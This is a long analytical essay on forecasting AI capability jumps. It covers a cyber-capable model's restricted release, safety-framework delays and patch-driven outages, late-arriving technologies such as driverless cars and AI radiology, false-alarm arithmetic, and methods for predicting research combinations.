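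The February estimate of the doubling time had looked solid. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and data from the evaluation group METR implied a similar figure, 4.2 months, for software tasks in general. The next two models still broke the trend. These checks test how well a line fits past results, so they can't rule out that a new combination of ingredients will change the slope.

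### Whether the warnings changed anything

Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and patch their own flaws first. It promised them up to $100 million in free use. The 2018 report had recommended that researchers consider giving only controlled access to systems that could be misused, though it is hard to show that this influenced Anthropic.

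The head start was short. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) noted that the AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The partners' head start was several weeks longer than 23 days because they started before the announcement, and Epoch AI's scores suggest that GPT-5.5 was somewhat weaker. Still, one company's restraint can delay access only until a competitor catches up. In October, Anthropic itself widened access by opening its most capable models, in three tiers, to security professionals who pass a check.

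OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had a more direct effect. Its April 2025 version requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches the highest level, Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's development until it had stronger safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

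A rule written in advance therefore changed what a company did, unlike most of the foresight in the earlier cases. But the framework was not the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites concern about a recent security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. The delay was also brief. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI would have released it otherwise.

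The protections also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest security functions and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Because a filter cannot easily distinguish a developer searching for a flaw from an attacker doing the same, both companies now try to check who the user is.

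The UK government also tried using frontier models to defend its own systems, as it describes in *When AI Leaves the Lab*. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. The same article reports that Google had disrupted the first known attack campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI.

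### The rush to patch

Finding flaws faster creates work for everyone who runs the software. In November 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Experts told the newspaper that hurried patches, which can fail because they change core parts of a system, were now a major cause of some outages.

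That month, Microsoft's email service, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency all had technical trouble within about a week, and the aviation failure grounded aircraft for hours. Many people suspected an attack. The US administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals or other hostile actors had caused them, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. In a separate event that month, hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system.

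Nobody has shown how many of the November outages resulted from patches for flaws that AI had found. If some did, those outages were a side effect of the defenders' head start. The warnings since 2018 had focused on attackers, and early access programmes such as Anthropic's were meant to let defenders find flaws first. Finding a flaw turned out to be quicker than patching it, which required organisations to test and install the patch on systems that people were using.

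## Combinations that were expected and came late

All six jumps described so far happened, so a forecaster who always predicted success would have been right about every one. To learn how often hopeful forecasts fail, we also need to look at combinations that well-informed people expected and that came late. Three examples from the 2010s are driverless cars, software that reads medical scans, and AI agents that use a computer as people do.

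### Driverless cars

Nissan (2013) promised several "commercially-viable" self-driving models by 2020, at realistic prices. Its test cars combined laser scanners, cameras, AI, and actuators that worked the steering and brakes. The company said this combination already let a car drive on a highway, change lanes and avoid collisions without a map.

Ford set a more demanding target in August 2016 (Korosec, 2016, *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021*). Its taxis would have no steering wheel or pedals and would do all the driving themselves within limits such as a particular part of a city. To get the ingredients, Ford invested $75 million in Velodyne, which made laser scanners, and bought or made deals with companies working on 3D maps and machine vision.

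Both announcements forecast a date and name the ingredients, which makes them more specific than almost anything published before AlexNet or GPT-3. Nissan's forecast is harder to score because the company also described the technology as "less input from the driver", which a lenient judge could apply to ordinary lane-keeping assistance.

In October 2022 Ford stopped funding Argo AI, the self-driving company it backed with Volkswagen, and wrote off $2.7 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that Ford would invest in driver assistance instead because it was achievable sooner. *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown* (Wessling, 2022) quotes the chief executive, Jim Farley, on what was still needed: cheap and reliable sensors, algorithms that can run on a car's limited computing power, and neural networks that can learn to drive in a complicated city more safely than a person. Ford had some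 version of all three in 2016, but none was good enough.

Demonstrations may have encouraged the optimism, because a short drive reveals little about rare problems. The best current figures come from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In the third quarter of 2026 its cars in California stopped for help from a remote worker 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 204 miles, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. A car with that record would finish a 10-mile demonstration without help

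(1 − 0.0049)^10 = 95% of the time.

But Waymo's fleet drove 33.3 million miles in those three months and stopped for help 161,824 times, or about 1,760 times a day.

Remote helpers are therefore an ingredient too, and neither Nissan's nor Ford's announcement mentioned them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a car which relies on them is not the driverless car that companies promised. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he describes a power cut that switched off traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions but sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

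Brooks also keeps a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that he collected from industry executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. These failures are weaker evidence than 18 independent ones would be, because the executives all expected much the same combination to work and could all be wrong for the same reason.

The sceptics were wrong as well. On 1 January 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before 2032, though with human helpers. At the start of 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching 10 US cities by the end of the year. By October it was operating in 15 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

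Driverless taxis arrived about three years after Ford's date, from a different company, and became common in some cities about two years after that. Waymo gave roughly 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026. Whether driverless taxis can make money is still unclear. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles that quarter without a passenger, and the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million. The affordable private car that Nissan promised for 2020 has not arrived.

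### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had built AlexNet, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that neither of the two other leading AI researchers on stage objected.

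The ingredients seemed to be in place. Neural networks had become very good at classifying images, and hospitals had large numbers of digital scans with a doctor's diagnosis attached. CheXNet, a free model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, came out a year later. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, it detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. In 2017, Hinton's forecast might have seemed to be coming true early.

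But CheXNet's success was limited to one question about one kind of image. Most later models are just as narrow, as Gans explains in a summary of Mousa's article. One looks for lung nodules and another for broken ribs, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. For many conditions, there are too few well-labelled scans to train a reliable model.

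Regulation, payment rules and uncertain liability add to the delay. In the United States, a developer who retrains an approved model needs new approval. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Nobody knows who would be liable if software missed a tumour, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

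Hinton's advice also treated reading scans as the whole job, when diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Meanwhile the caseload grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If software had taken over all the diagnosis and the other work had grown with the caseload, radiologists would still have had

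2/3 × 1.25 = 83%

as much work as in 2018. In reality, the number of radiologists in the US grew by about 10% in the decade after Hinton spoke, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He has a fair case on images alone, since Knowable Magazine judges that AI now matches or exceeds human performance there. That would mean the narrower forecast came true close to its outer limit of ten years. But in 2016 he gave bad advice about the whole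 profession.

It is hard to tell how much of the delay is technical. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and argues that the software isn't ready. Employment figures can't show which of them is right, because the payment rule would keep radiologists in work even if software read every scan perfectly. For the same reason, Gans seems too confident in finding the survival of radiologists reassuring about other jobs, many of which have no such rule. A better test would be to give software and radiologists the same ordinary week of scans, with no hint of what to look for, and count what each missed.

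### OpenAI's Universe

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, software for training agents to use a computer. An agent received the screen as pixels and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could practise anything people do on a computer. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) lists a thousand environments, mostly simple web games, with some browser tasks such as clicking a specified button or replying to an email. The aim was a single agent that could use its experience to master unfamiliar tasks quickly. Later agents might manage a person's email and calendar.

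OpenAI followed the example of ImageNet, hoping that a benchmark far too hard for existing methods would again draw researchers into solving it. The other ingredients were reinforcement learning, neural networks that could process images, and recordings of people doing the tasks. Clark (2016), a member of OpenAI's staff, suggested in the newsletter *Import AI* that the strategic contest in AI would now be about "environments and computation, rather than static datasets".

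OpenAI flagged the combination with Universe but, unlike Ford, set no date for it, so it missed no deadline. It also warned that solving Universe would take an agent "far outside the reach of current techniques".

The early results were mixed. An agent learned the game Pong in an hour and beat people at a very fast version of it. Some browser tasks were much harder, because an agent that started from nothing almost never stumbled on the right sequence of actions. Suppose a task takes five correct clicks in a row and each page has 20 things to click. An agent that clicks at random succeeds once in

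20^5 = 3.2 million attempts.

An agent that understands the labels and so picks the right button 80% of the time completes a task of five clicks in 0.8^5 = 33% of attempts. As with reasoning models, an agent can improve through reinforcement learning only if it sometimes succeeds.

The missing ingredient was a model that had already learned what words like "reply" and "checkout" mean. That came from pretraining on web text, the kind of static dataset Clark thought was losing importance. Environments became important later, once pretrained models were good enough to learn from them. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who also thinks ChatGPT could have come years earlier, has called Universe "a deeply correct idea, just a decade too early", according to TeamDay. Agents in 2026 can work on a computer for hours without help, which supports his view.

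### Four kinds of error

The reasons for the delays fall into four groups, and most of the cases involve several.

| Error | Driverless cars | Radiology | Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ingredient was missing | Remote helpers | Models that read a scan without being told what to look for | A pretrained language model |
| An ingredient was too weak | Costly sensors, networks less safe than people | Too few labelled scans of many conditions | Only 100 of the first 1,000 web games had a usable score to learn from |
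| Success in tests did not carry over | Highway demonstrations | One disease on one kind of scan | Simple games |
| Law or liability stood in the way | Rules against cars without steering wheels | Approval, payment and liability | None known |

Weak ingredients and rare problems seem to have delayed self-driving cars the most. Rules requiring steering wheels were an obstacle to Ford's design in 2016, but Farley didn't list them in 2022 among the breakthroughs still needed, and Amazon's Zoox now carries passengers in cars without steering wheels. For radiology, the main errors were generalizing from one question to a whole job and neglecting the law, while for Universe the main problem was a missing ingredient.

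A missing ingredient is the hardest of these errors to notice beforehand, because nobody in 2016 could have looked up how well GPT-3 would work. Someone could have found evidence of the other errors, for example by asking Ford how far its cars drove between problems or by reading Medicare's payment rules. The gap between tests and practice also matters for dangerous capabilities, since a model that answers biology questions well may give a novice little help in a real laboratory.

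### When being early is as bad as being wrong

After its deadline passes, a forecast that was only too early looks the same as a wrong one until the predicted technology arrives. Driverless taxis and computer-using agents did arrive late, so the people who expected them had roughly the right combination but the wrong year. Radiologists were also expected to become unnecessary, and so far they are still needed.

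For someone preparing, the difference matters if the preparation keeps its value while they wait. For example, a safeguard that costs $10 million a year and will prevent a $200 million loss wastes $50 million if it is put in place five years too soon, but it is still worth having. It stops being worthwhile only if it is 20 years too soon. If the safeguard takes five years to build, a warning five years early leaves just enough time to build it. But some preparations do harm until the event arrives. Radiologists often train for five or six years, so a country that had stopped training new ones in 2016, as Hinton advised, would have run short of them from about 2021, when there was a shortage of radiologists.

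An early warning is more useful if it names what is still missing. OpenAI wrote in 2016 that its agents did not carry experience over to new tasks. A reader could have watched for a system that did, and would have seen a clear sign in 2020, when GPT-3 picked up tasks from a few examples.

Delays in useful products are also a poor guide to delays in dangerous ones. Criminals don't wait for approval and insurance as hospitals do, and they need less reliability. When Mythos Preview first completed a simulated attack, it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, a rate that would make a taxi worthless but matters less to an attacker, who can often try again.

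### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a watcher has a list of 30 ingredients and wants to know which groups of four will produce a dangerous capability. The number of possible groups is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 27,405.

Suppose ten of them matter. The watcher is very good, catching 90% of those ten and wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest:

true alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms: 0.01 × 27,395 = 274

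Only 9 of the 283 alarms, or 3%, are true, because so few combinations matter. A flag from the watcher is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that a combination matters by 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90, but those odds started at about 1 in 2,740.

A watcher can improve the starting odds by considering only combinations that someone is already building. Suppose there are 200 of these, including eight of the ten that matter. The starting odds are then 8 to 192, or 1 to 24, and the same watcher does far better.

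| What the watcher considers | Wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 27,405 combinations | 1% | 9 | 274 | 3% |
| 200 that someone is building | 1% | 7.2 | 1.9 | 79% |
| 200 that someone is building | 10% | 7.2 | 19.2 | 27% |

The last row is probably more realistic. Most random combinations are absurd and easy to dismiss, but companies invest in the ones that look promising, so a watcher will make more mistakes among those. The combinations that Ford, Hinton and OpenAI predicted would all have passed this filter, because people were already building cars, scan readers and agents at the time.

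The filter also misses two of the ten combinations, because nobody is building them yet or the builders haven't disclosed their work. Secrecy limits the filter, as with the internal design document for the transformer and OpenAI's unpublished method for o1. Someone who relied on public projects would catch about 7 in 10 of the combinations that matter, instead of 9 in 10.

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the response to each alarm. If one expert can check a flagged combination in two weeks, checking all 283 alarms from the full list would take 566 weeks, or about a year for a team of eleven. That is a small amount of work for nine real warnings about dangerous capabilities. If every alarm meant halting a product or closing a training programme, the 274 false alarms would do serious damage, and people would start ignoring alarms well before the ninth real one.

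## What the cases have in common

The table compares the six jumps. Its flags and forecasts all come from documents that were public before the ability arrived.

| Jump | Main ingredients | Last to arrive | Earliest combination flag | Best dated forecast | Main surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 | Convolutional networks, graphics cards, ImageNet, dropout | Dropout, July 2012 | Scherer and Behnke, December 2009 | None | The size of the lead |
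| Transformer, 2017 | Attention, residual connections, translation data | Layer normalisation, July 2016 | Parikh and colleagues, June 2016 (partial) | None | That attention could replace recurrent networks |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Transformer, web text, pretraining, many chips | Software for splitting a model across chips, 2018 | OpenAI, February 2019 | None for an ability | Learning a task from examples in the prompt |
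| ChatGPT, 2022 | Pretrained model, human comparisons, free chat page | GPT-3.5, early 2022 | Kokotajlo, August 2021 | Kokotajlo, August 2021: chatbots in 2022 | The number of users |
| Reasoning and mathematics, 2024 to 2026 | Strong pretrained model, written working, checkable problems, Lean | GPT-4, March 2023 | Hassabis, June 2023 | Kokotajlo, August 2021: longer-running models in 2025 | The speed of the move from exams to famous open problems |
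| Software flaws, 2024 to 2026 | Fuzzing, models that write code, agent software | Long working memory, February 2024; reinforcement learning, September 2024 | DARPA, August 2023 | OpenAI, December 2025: its next models might reach High | The rise from a few finds to thousands |

Before every jump, someone had published at least part of the right combination of ingredients. Dated forecasts are much rarer, and Kokotajlo is the only outsider in the table who made one. Most of the surprises were about how well a combination worked, how fast it improved or how many people wanted it, and only the transformer surprised specialists mainly by working at all.

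The flag came almost three years before the jump in image recognition and 12 to 15 months before it in the other five cases, counting up to o1 for reasoning and the find in SQLite for software flaws. Those five similar lead times may reflect our search method, because a search that starts from a known jump favours documents that closely resemble it, and people tend to write those shortly beforehand. Ford's announcement and OpenAI's Universe looked like equally good flags in 2016, but the abilities they described took eight to ten years to arrive.

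Everyone in the flag column except Kokotajlo was working on the combination or funding it. This supports cutting false alarms by watching only what people are already building.

Once the last ingredient was public, the jump followed within about two years, and in 2012 within months. But nobody can be sure that an ingredient is the last one until the combination works. Dropout looked like just another training method, and nothing outwardly showed that GPT-4 was now good enough to learn from its own solutions.

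The six cases are also less independent than they look, because most of the later ones used the product of an earlier one, as happened in Arthur's simulated circuits. GPT-3 was a large transformer, ChatGPT came from an improved GPT-3, and the best flaw-finding agents were reasoning models. Someone who was right in 2019 about scaling up language models therefore had a head start on predicting four of the jumps, so the table is weaker evidence than six unrelated cases would be.

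A larger sample shows how common such jumps are. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 tests of vision and language. They sorted 1,079 curves of record scores by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little more | 378 | 35% |
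| Little progress, then a breakthrough | 241 | 22% |

By this count, extending the trend would have missed a breakthrough about a fifth of the time. The figure is rough because the method put every curve into one of three groups, even when the fit was poor. A flat stretch can also mean that few people were working on the problem.

### Whether datasets are the bottleneck

In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross offered a simple explanation for the timing of breakthroughs. He worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time of six well-publicised advances.

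| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Chess program Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text | 0 |
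| Quiz program Watson, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents | 1 |
| Image classifier GoogLeNet, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet | 4 |
| Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | A collection of over 50 games | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross concluded that data may have been the limiting factor. The algorithms for many breakthroughs might already be in the literature, lacking only a good enough dataset. If so, building datasets could lead to breakthroughs about ten times faster than inventing algorithms.

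The dataset was younger than the algorithm in all six cases. If either were equally likely to be younger, this would happen by chance once in 2^6 = 64 times. But Wissner-Gross chose the cases himself, and all of them were successes. Nobody counted the datasets that led to nothing. OpenAI's Universe, an attempt to repeat ImageNet's effect, came close to testing the theory directly, and it failed because the agents lacked a pretrained model.

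A more serious problem is that Wissner-Gross could choose which algorithm counted as the main one. He describes five of the six systems as using a "variant" of an old algorithm, and dates the original. But for the data he often dates the latest version. Watson's documents, for example, count as one year old because someone had updated them the year before. If he had also dated the latest variant of each algorithm, the algorithms would look much younger.

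The same choice arises for the jumps since 2012. For each of four jumps, the next table gives the ages of an old algorithm, a new algorithm and an important dataset. It leaves out ChatGPT, whose human comparisons OpenAI collected privately, and flaw-finding, which had no single main dataset.

| Jump | Older choice of algorithm | Newer choice of algorithm | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Convolutional network, 33 | Dropout, 0 | ImageNet, 3 |
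| Transformer, 2017 | Attention, 3 | Attention without a recurrent network, 1 | Translation data, 3 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Neural text prediction, 30 | Transformer, 3 | Web text, 6 |
| o1, 2024 | Reinforcement learning with search, 7 | Training on the model's own correct solutions, 2 | MATH, 3 |
| Average age in years | 18.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

The average algorithm is 18 years old with the older choices, as Wissner-Gross found, but younger than the average dataset with the newer ones. The method can therefore suggest that either datasets or algorithms are the bottleneck, depending on which choices are used.

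Wissner-Gross also left out hardware, except to remark that researchers optimise old algorithms for the machines of the day. Deep Blue ran on hundreds of chips designed for chess. AlexNet's graphics cards were about two years old, the transformer's chips about one and GPT-3's about three, so the same reasoning would make chips the bottleneck. But a new part isn't necessarily the bottleneck, because people usually work with recent equipment and data whether or not they need to. The transformer's new chips, for example, were probably not essential.

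Data and hardware also depend on each other. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), in *How Small is Big Enough?*, studied CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs in ten categories. Graduate students did most of the labelling at a 2008 summer school, supervised by Hinton, Krizhevsky and Nair. CIFAR-10 was small enough to use on a personal computer, so researchers could test many network designs on it before trying the best on ImageNet. Souza and colleagues argue that computing power was the main bottleneck until around 2010, and that open datasets became decisive once computing power was less scarce. If so, an ImageNet in 1995 would have been of little use to neural networks.

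Wissner-Gross also suggested that machines might need only the right data, with existing algorithms and hardware, to write long creative works, complete standard exams or even pass the Turing test within a few years. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The suggestion was fairly good about exams, since o1 scored 74% on a hard mathematics exam eight years later. But o1 needed a design that did not exist in 2016 and much more compute than anyone was using then. Wissner-Gross also expected the data to be collections of exams and conversations, whereas language models learn mostly from general web text. Specialised data became important later, once pretrained models could learn from it.

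### Dividing the credit

Epoch AI estimated how much each kind of ingredient contributed to progress in image recognition by fitting a formula to the results of about a hundred models on ImageNet. It attributed roughly 45% of the progress to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

These shares are Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting credit. The calculation adds the ingredients one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each ingredient the average of what it added. Suppose a faster chip or a better algorithm alone would raise a score by 2 points, and the two together would raise it by 10. Each adds 2 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so each gets credit for 5.

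| Order | Credit to the chip | Credit to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip, then algorithm | 2 | 8 |
| Algorithm, then chip | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Each of the two ingredients gets half the credit, although 6 of the 10 points appear only when both are present. A 45% share for algorithms therefore doesn't mean that algorithms alone would have produced 45% of the progress.

The 10% for data is also weaker evidence against Wissner-Gross than it seems. The analysis credits data only for growth in its amount, so data got no credit for the difference between two models trained on equally many images. Vision researchers kept using the same ImageNet images for years, so ImageNet could have been indispensable in 2012 and still have received almost no credit afterwards.

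Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. An earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI found a doubling every 16 months, based on a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet. According to Epoch AI, such estimates can vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard. The LSTM's disadvantage relative to the transformer likewise grew when the target was stricter.

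The evidence for language models is less settled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. There were too few data to test whether this gain varies with scale, so the paper assumes that it is the same at every scale. That assumption can be badly wrong, since the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

Some of the progress credited to algorithms may also come from better data, because studies often count everything that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. The researcher Beren argues that better data accounts for much of this remainder. The Chinese model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which Beren attributes mainly to training data that closely match the tasks people test. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply such data, each had revenue of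 around $1 billion. Both facts fit the argument but don't prove it, since Qwen3 also trained on more data, which takes more compute.

Beren suggests a good experiment that would hold compute fixed and train an old and a new recipe, each separately on old and new data. The four results would show how much each change adds alone and how much appears only when the two are combined. In the discussion that followed, one of Gundlach's co-authors pointed out that their own study could not settle the matter because it measured only prediction error. The co-author thought that many specific changes had produced many specific abilities, and that these are hard to count in the same units.

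That seems to describe the six jumps better than any single bottleneck does. The last ingredients to arrive were training methods, software and stronger general models, and none was a dataset. Someone who had watched only datasets since 2016, as Wissner-Gross's theory recommends, would have seen no clear sign that GPT-3 or o1 was coming.

### Predicting combinations by computer

If breakthroughs combine published parts, a computer might be able to search the literature for promising combinations. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 143,000 papers from 1992 to 2020. They extracted 64,719 concepts and linked any two that appeared together in a title or abstract, which gave nearly 18 million links. Ten programs used the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021 to rank 10 million unlinked pairs by how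 likely they were to be linked by 2021.

Each program was scored on how often it ranked a pair of concepts that later became linked above a pair that did not, so guessing would score 50%. The best programs reached 93%, and over 99.5% for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers. Surprisingly, the strongest relied on features that people had chosen, such as how many neighbours two concepts shared.

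A score of 93% is less useful than it sounds, because only about 1 to 3% of the pairs became linked. Suppose 2% did, or 200,000 of the 10 million. A program of roughly this quality might catch 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest:

correct flags: 0.80 × 200,000 = 160,000

wrong flags: 0.10 × 9,800,000 = 980,000

Only 14% of the method's flags would be correct, and a correct flag means only that researchers will mention two things together, not that the combination will work. Convolutional networks and graphics cards appeared together in a 2006 paper, six years before AlexNet, so the method would have had nothing to predict about the pair after that. The jumps also needed more than two ingredients, including some that rarely appear in abstracts, such as Mechanical Turk or a budget of $5 million.

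In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tried to predict something closer to whether an idea will work. They gave a language model descriptions of two methods from the same paper, with the results removed, and asked which had done better on most of the tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and let it look up older papers. They then tested it on 1,585 new pairs, each including at least one idea published after its knowledge cutoff.

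The trained system was right 77% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which is a little harsh. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted an inconsistent pair of answers as wrong, so guessing at random each time would have scored 25%.

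Human experts also found the task hard. On 45 pairs about language processing, a majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. The system did about as well (63.6%) on 35 unpublished ideas, which could not have been in its training data. Attaching the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system more likely to choose them.

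Two studies from 2026 extend this work. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports that small models trained for this task match or beat leading general ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, by researchers at Amazon and four universities, used records of more than 2,600 experiments that took 171,000 hours of chip time. Giving a model lessons from past experiments improved its ranking of new ones in the same setting by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the true order and 1 means a perfect match. When the model then helped choose which experiments to run, the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger. Lessons from other settings also helped, by 11.6%.

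Adding these records could improve predictions more than switching to a better model or letting the model reason for longer. But companies run many experiments that they never publish. If prediction depends on past results, the companies building a new ability will be in a better position than outsiders to predict it.

All these systems rank modest improvements under conditions similar to those of past experiments. A jump differs from past results, so a predictor trained on small experiments could easily have ranked the LSTM above the transformer.

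### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Tests of whether an AI could have foreseen a past discovery suffer from extreme hindsight, because a modern model has been trained on text describing the outcome. Telling the model to disregard that text doesn't reliably help, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Some researchers therefore train models only on old text.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more surprising, with the steepest rise for events of the 1950s and 1960s and a plateau after that. They also propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter in Igor Sikorsky's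 1935 patent.

A first test of how talkie handles unfamiliar ideas used Python, a programming language from the 1990s. After reading some example programs, talkie could solve a few problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, it was given the code for a simple cipher and had to write the code that reverses it, and it correctly changed a plus sign to a minus.

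Keeping later text out of a model's training data is difficult. When asked about 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed some New Deal laws, so its training data must have included some later text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks that uses questions about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the cutoff suggest a leak. But wrong answers are evidence against a leak only if the model can answer questions about earlier events, because otherwise it may be poor at recalling events in general.

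The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Demis Hassabis, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis proposes an "Einstein Test" for judging whether an AI has reached human-level intelligence. It is also a good test of whether an advance can be foreseen from its ingredients. General relativity combined special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, both of which Einstein had published by 1911, with the geometry of curved spaces, which mathematicians had already worked out.

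Levine and colleagues raise Hassabis's question but don't test it. Even with an earlier cutoff, talkie would be a poor candidate because it learned from English text, and much of the relevant work was in German or French. There may also be too little old text. They estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as good as the first ChatGPT, which often got long calculations wrong. If such a model failed, the reason might only be that it was too weak. A success would be much more informative, provided no later text had leaked into the training data.

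A more recent cutoff would provide far more training text and bear more directly on AI. Researchers could train a model on text up to the end of 2016, give it some chips and see whether it invents the transformer. They would need to exclude web pages edited after that date.

### Epoch AI's trial

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar trial by Epoch AI, with a gap of months instead of years. Epoch chose a training method that people had published in January 2026 and gave the problem to two models that had never seen the method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model had to invent a method that trained a language model better than a strong existing method did. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

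The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. The usual training for reasoning models gives each attempt a single score, which doesn't identify which of its hundreds of words caused a failure. But when a program crashes, the computer often produces an error message. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) explains how SDPO turns such messages into detailed guidance for training. A copy of the model that has seen the message acts as the teacher, so no stronger model is needed. SDPO combines reinforcement learning, error messages and training one model to imitate another, all of which already existed.

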